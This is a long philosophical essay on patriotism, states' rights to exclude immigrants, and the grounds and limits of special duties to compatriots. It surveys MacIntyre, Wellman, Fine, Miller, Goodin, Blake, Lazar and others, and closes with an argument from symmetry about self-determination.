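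Loyalty of his kind conflicts with a familiar picture of morality, in which a moral judgment is one that any rational person would make, whatever their birth or position. If two communities need the same scarce land to survive, impartial morality counts every person on both sides once. A patriot takes her own side and may be willing to go to war for it. MacIntyre describes a rival picture in which she need not be acting wrongly:

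1. People learn morality only in the version that a particular community lives by. Many societies teach children to honour their parents, for example, but they differ over what honouring them involves.
2. What justifies moral rules is the good they make possible, and people only ever find that good in the life of some particular community.
3. Acting morally is hard, and people keep it up largely because those around them expect it and help them do it.
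4. So people who lose their community are likely to lose their hold on morality too, which makes loyalty to the community a central virtue.

MacIntyre says that his conclusion depends entirely on whether the first three steps are true, and that his argument so far cannot settle whether they are.

A liberal can reply that where people learn a moral rule does not determine whom it applies to. MacIntyre himself explains the liberal view by comparing morality with mathematics, whose truths do not depend on who taught them. The comparison may be weak, since moral rules vary between societies far more than arithmetic does. But a child who learns in a Welsh village that she must keep her promises has not learned to keep them only to Welsh people. Some communities teach their children that they owe strangers nothing, and others that they must feed a stranger before they feed themselves, so the scope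 of a community's morality depends on what it teaches.

The claim about justification is more difficult, because it concerns people's reasons for being moral as well as how they became moral. If my reason for following the rules is the life I share with the people here, a foreigner's life seems to give me no reason to follow them. Yet MacIntyre grants that I might benefit just as much from a similar life somewhere else. Foreigners then have this good too, in their own communities. The conclusion that their good gives me no reason to act requires the further premise that only goods I take part in can give me reasons, and MacIntyre does not defend that premise.

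The third step is a psychological claim, and it is partly plausible, because people do behave better among others who expect it of them. But a family, a congregation or a workplace can encourage this at least as well as a nation of fifty million, and emigrants do not usually become dishonest when they leave home. Foreigners can also depend on a country for their moral education as much as citizens do. A girl whose foreign parents brought her to the country as a baby owes as much of her moral education to it as her classmates do, so MacIntyre's argument seems to favour counting her as a member.

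MacIntyre accepts the liberal charge that patriotism is "a permanent source of moral danger", because it puts the nation's survival beyond criticism, even if patriots can still criticize the government of the day. His example is Adam von Trott, a diplomat in the conservative German opposition to Hitler, whom the Nazis executed after the failed assassination attempt of 1944. Trott wanted to replace Hitler from within and save the German nation from destruction. To do so he had to appear loyal to the regime, and MacIntyre thinks he unavoidably strengthened it. MacIntyre argues that liberal morality is dangerous too, because every state needs soldiers who will risk their lives without first judging each war impartially, and a country of consistent liberals would therefore have trouble defending itself.

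In *Patriotism and Character*, Birondo looks for a position between this and the "moderate" patriotism of the philosopher Marcia Baron by modelling patriotism on Aristotle's account of friendship. The comparison is helpful because a person can be devoted to a friend without thinking that other people's friends matter less.

A government that relied on MacIntyre would also have to show that a shared and truthfully remembered history binds its people together, because he thinks patriotism makes sense only where one does. In his view, modern bureaucratic states tend to replace that bond with mutual self-interest, and what passes for patriotism in them is then an unjustifiable imitation.

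### Wellman's argument from freedom of association

Wellman, in *Immigration and Freedom of Association*, reaches a stronger conclusion than Walzer's without relying on culture or on any special source of morality. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate states have a right to self-determination.
2. Freedom of association is an essential part of self-determination.
3. Freedom of association includes the freedom not to associate.
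4. So a legitimate state has at least a presumptive right to refuse any would-be immigrant.

Wellman calls a state legitimate if it adequately protects its members' human rights and respects everyone else's, as Ferracioli (2012) explains in a review. Many existing states would fail this test. His argument does not depend on newcomers being different, so states that pass may turn away Canadians as freely as anyone else.

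Wellman moves from individuals to states through a series of examples. A woman whose father chooses her husband is not in control of her own life, even if he chooses well. A religious group that has to accept everyone who applies does not control its own affairs. Wellman thinks the same is true of a golf club, though much less is at stake, and of a state. He concludes only that states have a presumptive right to choose their members, but he argues that neither concern for global equality nor respect for individual liberty defeats it. He makes no exception even for refugees, because he thinks a state can meet its duties to them by protecting them where they are.

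Michael Blake, reviewing *Debating the Ethics of Immigration* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes the result as a nearly absolute right to close the borders. He suspects the truth is a more complicated set of permissions and rights.

One difficulty is that citizens disagree about whom to associate with. If a farmer wants to hire a foreigner and her neighbours vote to keep him out, it is not clear why the neighbours' freedom of association should prevail over hers. Wellman answers by appealing to Norway's secession from Sweden, an argument that Open Borders' *A Critique of Wellman’s ‘Immigration and Freedom of Association’* reproduces and then criticizes. In 1905, about 368,000 Norwegians voted for secession and only 184 voted against. If every individual's freedom of association had to prevail, those 184 could have blocked independence.

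This shows that a majority can sometimes decide for everyone, but the vote settled which political institutions Norwegians would share. It need not have stopped any of the 184 from hiring or marrying a Swede, whereas a closed border does place that kind of restriction on the farmer.

The blog post *Immigration and the "right to exclude"* (2012) raises a related problem about births. Parents add new members to a political community all the time without asking anyone else, and almost nobody thinks the community may forbid them. So even if citizens have some right to control their membership, other people's interests can override it. Wellman could reply that having children is a weightier interest than moving abroad. That is often true, but he would then have to compare interests case by case, and some would-be immigrants have very weighty ones.

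### Fine's objections

Sarah Fine's 2010 article *Freedom of Association Is Not the Answer* is the best-known reply to Wellman. She argues first that he pays too little attention to how exclusion affects outsiders. A golfer rejected by one club can join another or found one with her friends, but a person rejected by a state cannot found her own, because existing states have claimed nearly all the habitable land. The rejection may also separate her from her family or her best chance of a decent job. Liberals do not usually think freedom of association includes the freedom to seriously harm others, so an argument for a state's right to exclude must consider this harm from the start.

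Fine also argues that states are not the kind of association with the strongest claim to exclude. Drawing on the political theorist Stuart White, she says that claim belongs to intimate associations, such as marriages, and expressive ones, such as churches, which exist to promote a set of beliefs. Forcing these associations to accept unwanted members undermines their purpose. A liberal state is neither intimate nor expressive, because most of its citizens never meet and they are free to disagree about religion and how to live.

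Wellman partly answers this objection in his article. He agrees that choosing compatriots matters less than choosing a spouse, but he thinks the golf club example shows that a right can exist without being very important. He adds that citizens care what their country will become, and that newcomers who settle will eventually help decide that. This is a reasonable case that some right exists, but it does little to show that the right outweighs what the applicant stands to lose. Even modest competing interests would outweigh a presumption as weak as a golf club's.

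Vinx (2015), in *Does Freedom of Association Justify Restrictions on Immigration?*, doubts Wellman's argument from freedom of association because the model of collective rights behind it does not apply to states. Golfers choose to join their club and accept its procedures by joining, so it is easy to see how the club could exercise their freedom on their behalf. But most citizens acquired their membership at birth and cannot easily resign.

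Fine's remaining objection is that freedom of association does not explain a state's control over land. A state that refuses someone citizenship declines to associate with her politically, but stopping her at the border also keeps her out of a territory. A club may lock its doors because it owns or rents the building, and its right to the building does not come from freedom of association. Laegaard, in *Territorial Rights, Political Association and Immigration*, argues that Wellman's account has the same gap because he confuses the state as an institution with the people as a group, and jurisdiction over land with freedom to associate.

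A defender might borrow from Walzer and argue that if a democracy must offer citizenship to everyone who settles, it can control who becomes a citizen only by controlling who settles. This partly connects a right to choose members with a right to control entry, but tourists and seasonal workers would still have a case for entry, and the state's authority over the land would still need a separate justification.

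Blake's approach avoids some of these difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view that a state must protect the human rights of everyone on its territory, so each arrival places new duties on its residents. People may normally refuse duties that others impose on them without their consent. On this view, a state has much more reason to keep out someone whose rights are secure at home than someone whose rights are not. Critics answer that citizens never consented to their duties to one another either, so it is unclear why consent should matter only when a foreigner arrives. Even so, Blake's argument seems to fit the moral difference between a refugee and a comfortable Canadian better than Wellman's does.

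### Who does the choosing

All these arguments let existing members decide who belongs, so they lead to the same regress as a vote on who may vote, or a choice of whose wishes an AI should extrapolate. A people cannot have chosen its first members through self-determination, because a people does not exist until it has members.

Today's citizens could still have the right to decide about immigration despite this regress. A club whose founder picked the first members on a whim can still run a fair admissions process a century later. But the regress does show that a people's authority over admission cannot come from having created itself, since in most cases wars, royal marriages and colonial officials determined who would be in it.

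Frederick Whelan offers another basis for that authority. In a democracy, people live under rules they have made, so the group that votes on a law must be roughly the same as the group that lives under it. The two groups would differ if the membership changed constantly. Phillip Cole replies that democracy works perfectly well in the regions of federal states, even though people move freely between them and vote wherever they live.

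Cole also applies the democratic argument to applicants for entry. If coercing people gives them a claim to a say, applicants should have a say in immigration law, because it coerces them too. Almost everyone on earth would then be entitled to a say in a country's immigration policy, since the policy applies to them. A defender of borders can answer that being refused entry to one country is minor compared with living under all its laws, so it supports a smaller claim, such as a right to a hearing and a reason for the refusal. That seems right for most applicants, but it is less convincing for those who have nowhere else to go.

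The regress matters most when a group uses its control over membership to remove people. A government that strips a minority of citizenship and then holds a referendum on the policy may win by a wide margin, because it has already excluded the people most likely to vote against it. Walzer's rule that a state must accept everyone who lives on its territory forbids this, but the rule does not come from the group's own decision.

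### Whether nations exist before politics

Nationalists answer that a nation exists before anyone draws a border or holds a vote, because its members already recognize one another as belonging together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a nation of this kind as a solution to the boundary problem, since it identifies the people who will govern themselves.

This requires some way of telling which groups are nations. In an 1882 lecture that remains the usual starting point, the French historian Ernest Renan named two conditions: a shared legacy of memories and a present wish to go on living together. He dismissed race, language and religion as inessential. His conditions are a little too broad, since the Amish meet them. The encyclopedia adds that members must believe something politically relevant sets them apart from their neighbours, and that this belief cannot be wholly false.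 Wanting a state is not enough by itself either, since a large vote for independence in Texas would not make Texans a nation.

Paul Gilbert proposes defining a nation as the kind of group that has a presumptive right to a state. That definition would not help here, because the point of identifying the nation first was to find out who holds the right.

Ukraine is a good test, because the Russian government denies that Ukrainians are a separate nation. Renan's first condition does not settle the dispute. Russians and Ukrainians both trace their history to the medieval state centred on Kyiv, and each can tell that history as the story of one people or of two. Language and religion would not settle it either, since many Ukrainians grew up speaking Russian and both countries are mainly Orthodox.

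The wish to live together gives a much clearer result. In December 1991, more than 90% of voters in Ukraine chose independence, with a majority in every region. Renan's condition requires the wish to be mutual, so it would not be met however many Russians wanted to share a nation with Ukrainians. This answers a Russian nationalist who might object that the whole of a larger Russian nation should have voted. Almost any division of Ukraine into voting districts would also have produced majorities for independence, so the regress does little to weaken Ukraine's claim as a whole.

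It is harder to say that the nation existed before politics. In March 1991, about 70% of voters in Soviet Ukraine supported keeping a reformed Soviet Union. That ballot and the December independence referendum asked different questions, but much of the change came from political events in between, especially the failed coup in Moscow that August. National feeling also depends on institutions over longer periods. Many historians think nations could form only once printing and widespread literacy let strangers imagine themselves as one community, and governments usually run the schools that teach people to read.

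It is even less clear where a nation's boundaries should lie. In Crimea only 54% voted for independence, and Crimeans voted as part of Ukraine only because the Soviet leadership had transferred the peninsula from Russia in 1954. Russia justified its 2014 annexation of Crimea with a referendum held under military occupation and in Crimea alone, a unit that gave the result Russia wanted. A fair vote would have been far better evidence of what Crimeans wanted, but it still could not have shown whether they were entitled to decide without the rest of Ukraine. Appealing to the nation does not settle that either, because Crimea contained people who thought of themselves as Ukrainian, Russian and Crimean Tatar, often living on the same street.

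## What compatriots owe one another, and why

Most people think they owe more to compatriots than to foreigners, and governments act accordingly, spending far more on domestic schools and hospitals than on foreign aid. Such a duty is a special obligation, meaning that a person owes it to some people but not to everyone. It is also an associative duty if it comes from being in a group or relationship, whether or not the person chose to be in it.

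In *The Limits of National Partiality*, McMahan thinks that having special obligations to some people conflicts less than it seems to with the idea that all people matter equally. A mother can believe that her son is worth no more than any other child and still feed him first, because how she ought to treat a child depends partly on her relation to him. A nationalist can say something similar about compatriots, but she cannot base her argument on caring more about them. A mother who feels nothing for her son still has duties to him, and if strong feeling were enough, a racist could justify favouring his own race.

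So the relationship itself has to justify the favouritism. Almost everyone accepts partiality within a family, and most people condemn partiality towards one's own race, though McMahan makes an exception for solidarity among victims of oppression. In *The justification of national partiality* (1997), Thomas Hurka asks whether national partiality is more like family partiality or racial partiality.

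### Relationships that are valuable in themselves

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler defends associative duties in general, and friendship illustrates his argument. A friendship makes life better apart from any favours the friends do each other. Part of valuing it for its own sake is seeing the friend as having a special claim to one's help. Someone who says he treasures a friendship, but gives his friend's troubles no more weight than a stranger's, probably does not value it as much as he thinks.

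Miller extends this argument to nations. His test for genuine associative duties has three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

- The relationship is valuable in itself, so that people's lives go better for being part of it, apart from any further benefits.
- The duties are integral to the relationship, which would not be the same without them.
- The relationship does not rest on injustice, either to its members or to outsiders.

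The Ku Klux Klan fails the third condition because it exists to oppress other people. It might seem to meet the first two, since its members may find real comradeship in it and may regard looking after one another as part of membership. Because the group fails the third, shared membership gives a Klansman no duty to hide another from the police, although he may have ordinary duties to him as a neighbour or a brother.

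It is less clear that nations meet these conditions. On the first, Miller thinks it is part of a person's good to belong to a community that has created things of value over many generations. Many exiles would agree, but other people emigrate happily and never regret leaving.

The second condition is harder to meet. If French people stopped giving priority to one another's interests, they would still share a language, a history and a government, and they might still want to govern themselves. Miller would say the nation had lost something essential, because he thinks of a nation as a group of people committed to one another. But some mutual commitment could be essential to a nation without extending to every part of life. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* makes a similar point about colleagues. Someone may have a special reason to help a colleague with his work, but not with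 a second job he takes elsewhere. Partiality between compatriots might likewise apply to maintaining a shared health service but not to choosing whom to rescue from a fire.

As for the third condition, most nations have committed serious injustices. Miller distinguishes relationships that are unjust by their nature from valuable ones whose members sometimes act unjustly. A family, for example, can cheat its neighbours and still be worth having. The white nation that defenders of apartheid wanted to preserve was unjust by its nature, but the South African nation that has existed since 1994 need not be.

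Some critics put all nations in the first group, because nations claim a right to keep outsiders away from their territory's resources even when those outsiders suffer severely as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this assumes nations may not give their own members priority, which is the point in dispute. That seems fair, but a defender of nations cannot assume the opposite either, so the test does not settle this point.

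If nations do pass, their members owe one another more than fellow citizens would owe as partners in a common scheme. Citizens benefit when others obey the law and pay their taxes, so they owe the same in return. Under strict reciprocity, each person would get back roughly what she put in. Miller thinks shared nationality supports a looser arrangement, in which the better-off also pay for people who may never repay them. He also thinks shared nationality helps explain why citizens may set up such a scheme for themselves and exclude outsiders.

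### Most compatriots are strangers

A Canadian will never meet most other Canadians, so friendship may be a poor model for what she owes them. McMahan adds that members of a nation, unlike members of a small group, have to assume what they have in common rather than knowing it. Most people are born into their nation, and nobody checks whether they have the supposed national character.

In *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality* (his answer to Nils Holtug, despite the title), Miller separates two versions of this complaint. He does not accept the first, that compatriots have nothing in common beyond living in the same state, so two French people are no more alike than a French person and an Afghan. He largely agrees with the second, that the similarities are real but artificial because schools and other institutions produce them. He mentions a picture of children in Alsace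 in 1918 learning to think of France, instead of Germany, as their homeland. He does not think the artificiality matters if all sections of the community can help revise the national identity and that identity supports democracy and social justice.

This makes Miller's position less secure. The test required a relationship that is valuable in itself, but he now defends the national community largely by its good effects. His argument therefore depends on the claim that a shared identity produces trust and solidarity, and the evidence for that is mixed.

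Holtug also asks what someone should do if two children need rescuing and she can help only one. He thinks it would be obscene to ask about their nationalities before choosing. Miller suspects that Holtug is reducing nationality to shared tastes, and agrees that it would be bizarre to save a fellow Swede because he too likes pickled herring and IKEA furniture. But Miller says that having a national identity means being committed to other people in the expectation that they will return the commitment. On his view, a Swede rescues her compatriot first because she would expect him to do the same for her.

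Expected reciprocity explains why nationality is more than a matter of taste. But members of the Klan can also expect reciprocity from each other, so it can justify partiality only if the relationship is also a good one. The argument also applies better to adults than to the children in Holtug's example, since neither the Swedish four-year-old nor the Somali one has made a commitment to anyone.

Hurka has another way to explain duties between strangers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he judges a relationship by how close its members are and how much good it has produced over its history. Families are much closer than nations, but he thinks that, at least in a country like Canada, people benefit about as much from the rule of law and public health care as from their families.

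A critic may object that health care is useful in the way insurance is, whereas much of what a family offers is valuable for its own sake. The encyclopedia suggests that taking an active part in the community that produces the benefits is valuable for its own sake. This improves the argument, but it makes the duties depend on what the community has achieved. People in a collapsed state have few shared achievements, and they may need one another's help more than Canadians do. A woman who became a citizen last year took no part in earlier achievements, but most people would think her compatriots owe her as much as they owe any other citizen.

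Some of the benefits may also have come at other people's expense. Leopold II used profits from the Congo to pay for public buildings in Belgium. Belgians' shared history of enjoying those buildings hardly gives them a reason to favour one another over the Congolese. Hurka's approach therefore needs some way of subtracting the harm a nation has done from the good, and the result could vary greatly between countries.

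### Citizens who do not identify with the nation

If duties between compatriots come from a shared identity, a citizen who does not share it seems to owe nothing to her compatriots and be owed nothing by them. A Catalan separatist, for example, may pay taxes in Spain without feeling Spanish. Hardly anyone thinks this permits Spanish hospitals to treat her worse or permits her to stop paying taxes.

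Miller replies that national identities have many strands and can change. That may mean fewer people feel left out, but it does not explain what compatriots owe those who still do. He can appeal here to reciprocity between citizens, since the separatist benefits from Spanish law and helps uphold it whether or not she feels Spanish. But he thinks reciprocity alone supports less redistribution than nationality does. So his theory is least definite about the duty to support her if she becomes too ill to work, which is when the question matters most to her.

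A theory could avoid this problem by basing duties on political institutions instead of identity, because a person can live under institutions without feeling attached to them.

### Burdens that a state may place only on its citizens

Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, points out that states must treat foreigners *better* than citizens in several ways. He takes settled principles of domestic and international law as a rough guide to what people believe is right, and gives these examples among others:

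- A state may conscript its citizens even if they live abroad, but not foreigners who live in the country. (The United States, he notes, does conscript permanent residents.)
- It may tax citizens who live abroad, but not foreigners on what they earn in other countries.
- Britain may requisition a British ship in Dutch waters, but not a Dutch ship in British waters, except in an extreme emergency.
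- A state may dam a river to the disadvantage of its own citizens downstream, but not if the river crosses a border and the people downstream are foreigners.
- It may let factories emit fumes that harm its citizens, but not fumes that do the same harm across the border.
- It may limit what citizens can recover for industrial accidents. American law at the time capped the liability of nuclear operators at $560 million. Had a reactor in Detroit melted down and polluted Canada, Goodin says, international law would not have let the cap limit what Canadians could claim.

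These rules are hard to explain if partiality simply means giving compatriots' interests more weight. On that view, harming a citizen is worse than doing the same harm to a foreigner, so a government that had to send smoke either over its own citizens or abroad should send it abroad. The American voters in Arrhenius's example would be right to move the nuclear test to the Mexican border. Few people believe this. Most think a state should help its citizens first but be at least as careful not to harm foreigners as it is not to harm citizens.

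A defender of favouritism might say that being compatriots creates new duties, much as a lease creates duties between a landlord and a tenant. That would explain why citizens receive extra help, but not why they lose some protections against harm.

Goodin's evidence has limits. Governments may agree not to pollute one another's rivers to avoid conflict, not because they have thought about what foreigners deserve. Citizens may also have to accept burdens that foreigners do not, because citizens can vote on them. So Goodin's examples count against simply weighting compatriots' interests more heavily, but they do not rule out every kind of partiality. Miller can accept most of the examples, because he claims priority for compatriots mainly in the distribution of help.

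Goodin rejects another explanation that seems to fit both the burdens and the benefits: that a state is a kind of mutual-benefit society, whose members put up with conscription and taxes because they gain more than they lose. He objects that such a society would choose its members by what they contribute. It would have to admit guest workers as members after years of contributing, yet many states refuse them membership. It would also have no reason to support people born with disabilities so severe that they will always take out more than they put in. States do support them, and Goodin thinks they are right to.

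### General duties divided among states

Goodin concludes that duties to compatriots are general duties, which everyone has to everyone else, and that particular states have the job of carrying them out. He compares this with a crowded beach. If hundreds of people rush in to help a struggling swimmer, they will obstruct one another and some may drown, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. The lifeguard has a special duty to the swimmer only because everyone already had a reason to save the swimmer and somebody had to be in charge.

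Hospital patients do better with one doctor each than with a small share of every doctor's time. Goodin thinks citizenship likewise assigns each person a state responsible for protecting her. People may also find it easier to look after those they like or who share their language. He treats this as a reason to draw borders around such groups, but not as the source of duties to compatriots.

On this account the special duty has no force of its own, so it gives way when the system fails. If a clerical error leaves a hospital patient off every doctor's list, all the doctors become responsible for that patient. Similarly, all other states together become responsible for refugees and for people whose own state cannot or will not protect them, although no single state has a duty to take in a given refugee. If some states have too few resources to look after their many people, other states should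 give them more. Goodin thinks such failures are common enough that giving priority to compatriots is often, and perhaps usually, wrong in the world as it is.

One of the two objections Goodin discusses is that a very poor country might serve its people better by becoming a colony of a rich one. He replies that this would follow only if its people had no strong interest in governing themselves and the colonial power really looked after them. His answer is reasonable, but it relies on an interest in self-government that his account of assigned duties does not explain.

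The other objection is that Goodin's view seems to require well-off Swedes to send all their food to starving people abroad, since the Swedish welfare state would then feed their children. Goodin replies that their main duty to people abroad is to organize politically so that Sweden as a whole does more. This reply avoids the absurd result, but it also makes the duty easier for an individual Swede to neglect, because she can always say she is waiting for the government.

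Miller disagrees with Goodin more fundamentally, because he denies that duties to compatriots are just a convenient way of dividing up duties to humanity. Suppose Norway and Portugal swapped responsibility for their populations, and services in both countries stayed as good as before. Goodin's account gives neither population a reason to object, unless it again relies on their interest in governing themselves. Someone who thinks they would still have lost something probably believes that the relationship between compatriots matters for its own sake.

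### Living under the same coercive law

Michael Blake bases duties between compatriots on the state's power over people in its territory. A state makes people pay taxes, enforces some contracts and not others, and punishes those who break its rules. Blake argues that this coercion restricts people's control over their own lives, so the state owes each of them a justification they could reasonably accept. A poor citizen has to obey laws that protect her rich neighbour's property, even though the law could distribute wealth differently. This gives her a reason to object to the gap between them, even if she has enough to live on.

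A foreigner who does not live under that law cannot make the same complaint. Blake thinks she has a claim to the conditions she needs to run her own life, such as food, security and basic freedoms, but no claim to be as well off as people in the richer country. His view therefore starts from an impartial principle, which applies to everyone but requires more of a state towards the people it coerces.

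Thomas Nagel adds that a state acts in its citizens' name. The state expects them to uphold the law as well as obey it, which makes them in some sense the law's joint authors. They can therefore ask why laws they are supposed to regard as their own leave some of them with much less than others. Nagel thinks that people have duties to relieve severe need abroad, but that duties to limit inequality arise only within a state.

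This approach suits people who are sceptical about nations. In *Patriotic Bias and Institutional Coercion*, an undergraduate thesis, Hoogvliet (2011) rejects arguments that appeal to the intrinsic value of nations or compare them to families, but uses Blake's account to defend special duties. Blake's account covers the Catalan separatist, because Spanish law applies to her whatever she feels. But it also covers foreigners who live in Spain, and it mostly excludes Spaniards who settled in Argentina decades ago. The duties therefore don't really depend on being compatriots, and they could extend much further if one nation's AI exercised power over people everywhere.

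States already coerce outsiders by using force to keep migrants out. Blake can reply that states have far more power over their residents. This shows that residents have a stronger claim, but migrants may still have some claim.

Tyranny poses a further problem for Nagel's version. If duties to limit inequality depend on a government acting in its subjects' name, a dictator who openly ruled by force alone would seem to owe his subjects less. Nagel answers that even a colonial government expects people to uphold its laws and claims to serve their interests. That probably covers most colonial governments, but it stretches the idea of joint authorship a long way, since the subjects may have written none of the laws and opposed all of them.

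Neither Blake nor Nagel gives the Swede a reason to rescue her compatriot first. Their arguments concern the fairness of a legal and economic system, and they leave much of ordinary national loyalty unexplained.

### Duties nobody chose

Hardly anyone chooses a nationality, so critics often conclude that it is "morally arbitrary" and should not affect how well people's lives go. Miller thinks this argument confuses two meanings of "arbitrary". A feature may be arbitrary because the person did not choose it, or because it is irrelevant to the decision at hand. An actor did not choose his blue eyes, but they are relevant if the script describes a blue-eyed character. So people's nationality may be relevant to what others owe them even if they did not choose it.

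He seems right about that, but it does not show that nationality *is* relevant. Miller accepts that people who already believe nobody should be worse off because of bad luck will still think national inequalities are unjust.

Another objection is made on behalf of the people who have to carry out the duties. Scheffler calls it the voluntarist objection, and Seth Lazar discusses it in *A Liberal Defence of (Some) Duties to Compatriots*. Its crudest form is that people have no duties they did not agree to. This is hard to believe, since assaulting strangers is wrong even for someone who never promised not to. In a narrower form, which Lazar thinks is more plausible, the objection is that associative duties restrict some people more than others without their consent, whereas general duties limit everyone's freedom equally and people choose to make promises.

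Scheffler replies that people need close relationships as well as freedom from constraints, and that these relationships cannot exist without duties. Somebody who refused every duty she had not agreed to would be freer in one sense, but her life would probably be much worse. This argument is persuasive for parents and friends. Whether it works for compatriots depends on how much that relationship contributes to a person's life, and on which duties it requires.

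Lazar tries to answer this for citizens of a liberal state without assuming that they share a nationality:

1. People have duties of justice to everyone, but at present they need state institutions to carry them out. Liberal citizens are people who do justice to one another by sustaining such institutions.
2. This relationship is valuable for its own sake, because people's self-respect depends partly on others treating them as equals. A vote shows a citizen that her judgment counts, for example, and when the courts punish someone who attacked her, her fellow citizens take her side.
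3. A relationship can justify a duty if it could not survive in the real world without that duty, and if it is worth the loss of freedom.
4. Corrupt politicians, terrorists and hostile governments threaten just institutions. So citizens owe it to one another to protect and improve them.

One might object that citizens are only customers who pay the state for a service, as Einstein reportedly thought. Lazar replies that any state redistributes to some extent, because its police and army also protect people who cannot pay. In his view, protecting them already means recognizing them as equals, even if taxpayers complain.

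He does not think the argument can show that citizens owe justice only to one another. Liberal citizenship consists of doing justice to one another, so it would be circular to say that people must do justice because citizenship is valuable. The argument also does not support favouring compatriots in general. If a Dane gives to a hospital in Kenya instead of one in Denmark, Danish courts and elections carry on as before, and she is still a fellow citizen of other Danes.

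The remaining duty is to vote, support organizations that watch the government, and do other things that keep institutions healthy. Lazar suggests more tentatively that it might also require people to risk their lives in war. The duty can apply in an imperfect state, provided its institutions really aim at justice. It can override duties to people elsewhere, but a benefit to compatriots is not always enough to justify this.

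His argument is less vulnerable than Miller's to doubts about national identity, and it is clearer about why the duty exists. But fellow citizens may not be the only people who owe this duty. If justice is universal, as Lazar believes, everyone may have some reason to defend Danish courts. Danes are better placed to do it and have more at stake, but this could make their duty an assigned one of the kind Goodin describes.

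### When partiality adds to existing advantages

Duties to compatriots may be unfair to everyone else, even if people are willing to accept them. Scheffler calls this the distributive objection. A poor person in Norway has a special claim on some of the richest people in the world, while a poor person in Malawi has a special claim on people who mostly have little to give. Norwegians may feel that they are making sacrifices for each other, but to someone in Malawi, they are keeping their help among people who were already well off.

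Tan puts global justice first, so how much partiality his view permits depends on what global justice requires. Rich countries will have little left over for favouring their own members if everyone in the world has a claim to equal resources, but considerably more if justice requires only that everyone has enough. Miller takes the second view and understands "enough" in terms of basic human rights. Charles Beitz accepts that people have special responsibilities to their compatriots, but thinks the defensible ones are much less extensive than people usually suppose.

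Miller also denies that global duties always come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pandemic in which vaccine is still scarce. An impartial policy would give it first to the people at greatest risk, wherever they live. A policy of national priority would first vaccinate all citizens at serious risk, then send doses to countries that would otherwise have none. The difference is limited because neither policy lets a country vaccinate healthy young citizens while frail people elsewhere go without.

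Miller divides the duty to respect human rights into several duties of different strengths. The duty not to violate people's rights is very strict and leaves little or no room for favouring compatriots. The duty to step in when another government has failed its people is weaker, so duties at home can more easily outweigh it. This fits Goodin's examples, in which states must avoid harming foreigners but may help their own citizens first.

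*What do we owe others as a matter of global justice* (2008) objects that Miller still leaves unclear how strong duties to help foreigners are compared with duties to compatriots, and who should carry them out. Miller's reply to Holtug does not settle this. He imagines a malnourished man called Ismail in a refugee camp in Mogadishu, and says that the strength of his own reason to donate depends on who caused Ismail's situation, whether others will help and whether anyone has a special duty to help. Cosmopolitans can accept nearly all of this and need only deny that Ismail's nationality also affects how strong the reason is.

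### How the grounds differ in practice

Even within one country, these grounds lead to different results for a Filipino nurse who has worked in Norway for twenty years without becoming a citizen and a man with a Norwegian passport who has never lived there. For Blake and Nagel, the nurse has by far the stronger claim on Norway. On Goodin's account, Norway is responsible for the man and the Philippines for the nurse, although Norway would share responsibility for her if the Philippines failed to protect her. Hurka's account favours the nurse because she has spent those twenty years contributing to Norwegian hospitals. Miller's answer would depend on whether each of them shares in Norwegian national identity.

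| Ground | What members owe one another | Who counts as a member | Strength against duties to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relationship valuable in itself | Social justice, and some priority when help is scarce | People who share the national identity | Sometimes stronger, but no excuse for violating rights |
| A shared history of doing good | Greater concern for one another's interests | People who took part in producing the benefits | Varies with the nation's record |
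| Subjection to the same coercive law | A fair distribution of wealth and opportunity | Everyone who lives under the law, including foreign residents | Outsiders can claim enough to live on, but not equality |
| General duties assigned to states | The protection and help that everyone owes to everyone | People assigned to the state, usually its citizens | Gives way when outsiders have no capable protector |
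| Liberal co-citizenship | Protecting and improving just institutions | Citizens of a state that aims at justice | Sometimes stronger, but no general favouritism |

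## What these arguments permit a nation to do to outsiders

If Norway owes its own people more than it owes a farmer in Malawi, then it should help its own people first. But it doesn't follow that Norway may also make decisions that the farmer will have to live with.

A nation that appeals to self-determination or to duties between compatriots could be claiming any of these things:

- It may spend its own resources on its members before it helps anyone else (the spending claim).
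- It may decide its own affairs without giving outsiders a vote (the self-rule claim).
- It may decide matters that shape outsiders' lives, also without giving them a vote (the claim to decide for others).

A politician who promises to put the nation first might mean any of them, but they need different premises.

### Favouring people and having authority over them

The arguments for partiality mostly support the spending claim. If compatriots have a special relationship, or live under the same coercive law, their government has a reason to build their hospitals before anyone else's. But the money has to be the nation's own, which rules out gains like Leopold's profits from the Congo. *Reasonable impartiality and priority for compatriots* (2005), a critique of liberal nationalism, adds that a state must first meet any special duties it has to people abroad, and that a general duty to fight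 poverty and gross global inequality limits what compatriots may do for each other. Miller could easily accept the point about special duties, but he rejects equality as a standard for the whole world.

The claim to self-rule depends on the arguments for self-government, which don't require favouring anyone. A country whose citizens gave most of their income to strangers could object to foreign rule as strongly as a selfish one.

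A duty to favour some people does not support a claim to decide for others. A mother who must feed her son first has no right to decide what her neighbours eat. A lawyer must put her client's interests ahead of the other side's, which is a good reason for someone else to decide the case. Such duties govern how people use the powers and resources they already have, and do not give them new ones.

Emergencies are a partial exception. A father may break into an empty cabin to save his daughter from freezing, but he should pay for the damage and does not become the cabin's owner. A nation facing famine might similarly justify some intrusion on its neighbours for as long as the famine lasted.

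The arguments for self-government do not support a nation's claim to decide for outsiders either. If the members of a group are usually the best judges of what it needs, that is true of foreign groups too. If it matters that citizens can see their institutions as their own, it also matters for people abroad, who would find it hard to see another country's government that way.

Consent can give one country authority over matters in another. Liechtenstein uses the Swiss franc and belongs to a customs union with Switzerland, so Swiss officials make many decisions that affect it. But Liechtenstein agreed to this and can leave. This consent comes from the people who will live with the decisions, and another nation cannot give it for them by holding its own vote.

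### The argument from symmetry

Self-determination is supposed to be a right of peoples in general, so a nation that relies on it has to grant the same right to others. The argument from symmetry uses this to limit what the right can include:

1. Every people that meets the relevant conditions has a right to self-determination, and no people has more of it than another.
2. The right protects a people's control over its own political affairs.
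3. If one people's right included taking away another's control over its affairs, the second people would not have the protection that the right is supposed to give.
4. So no people's right to self-determination includes destroying another people's self-determination.

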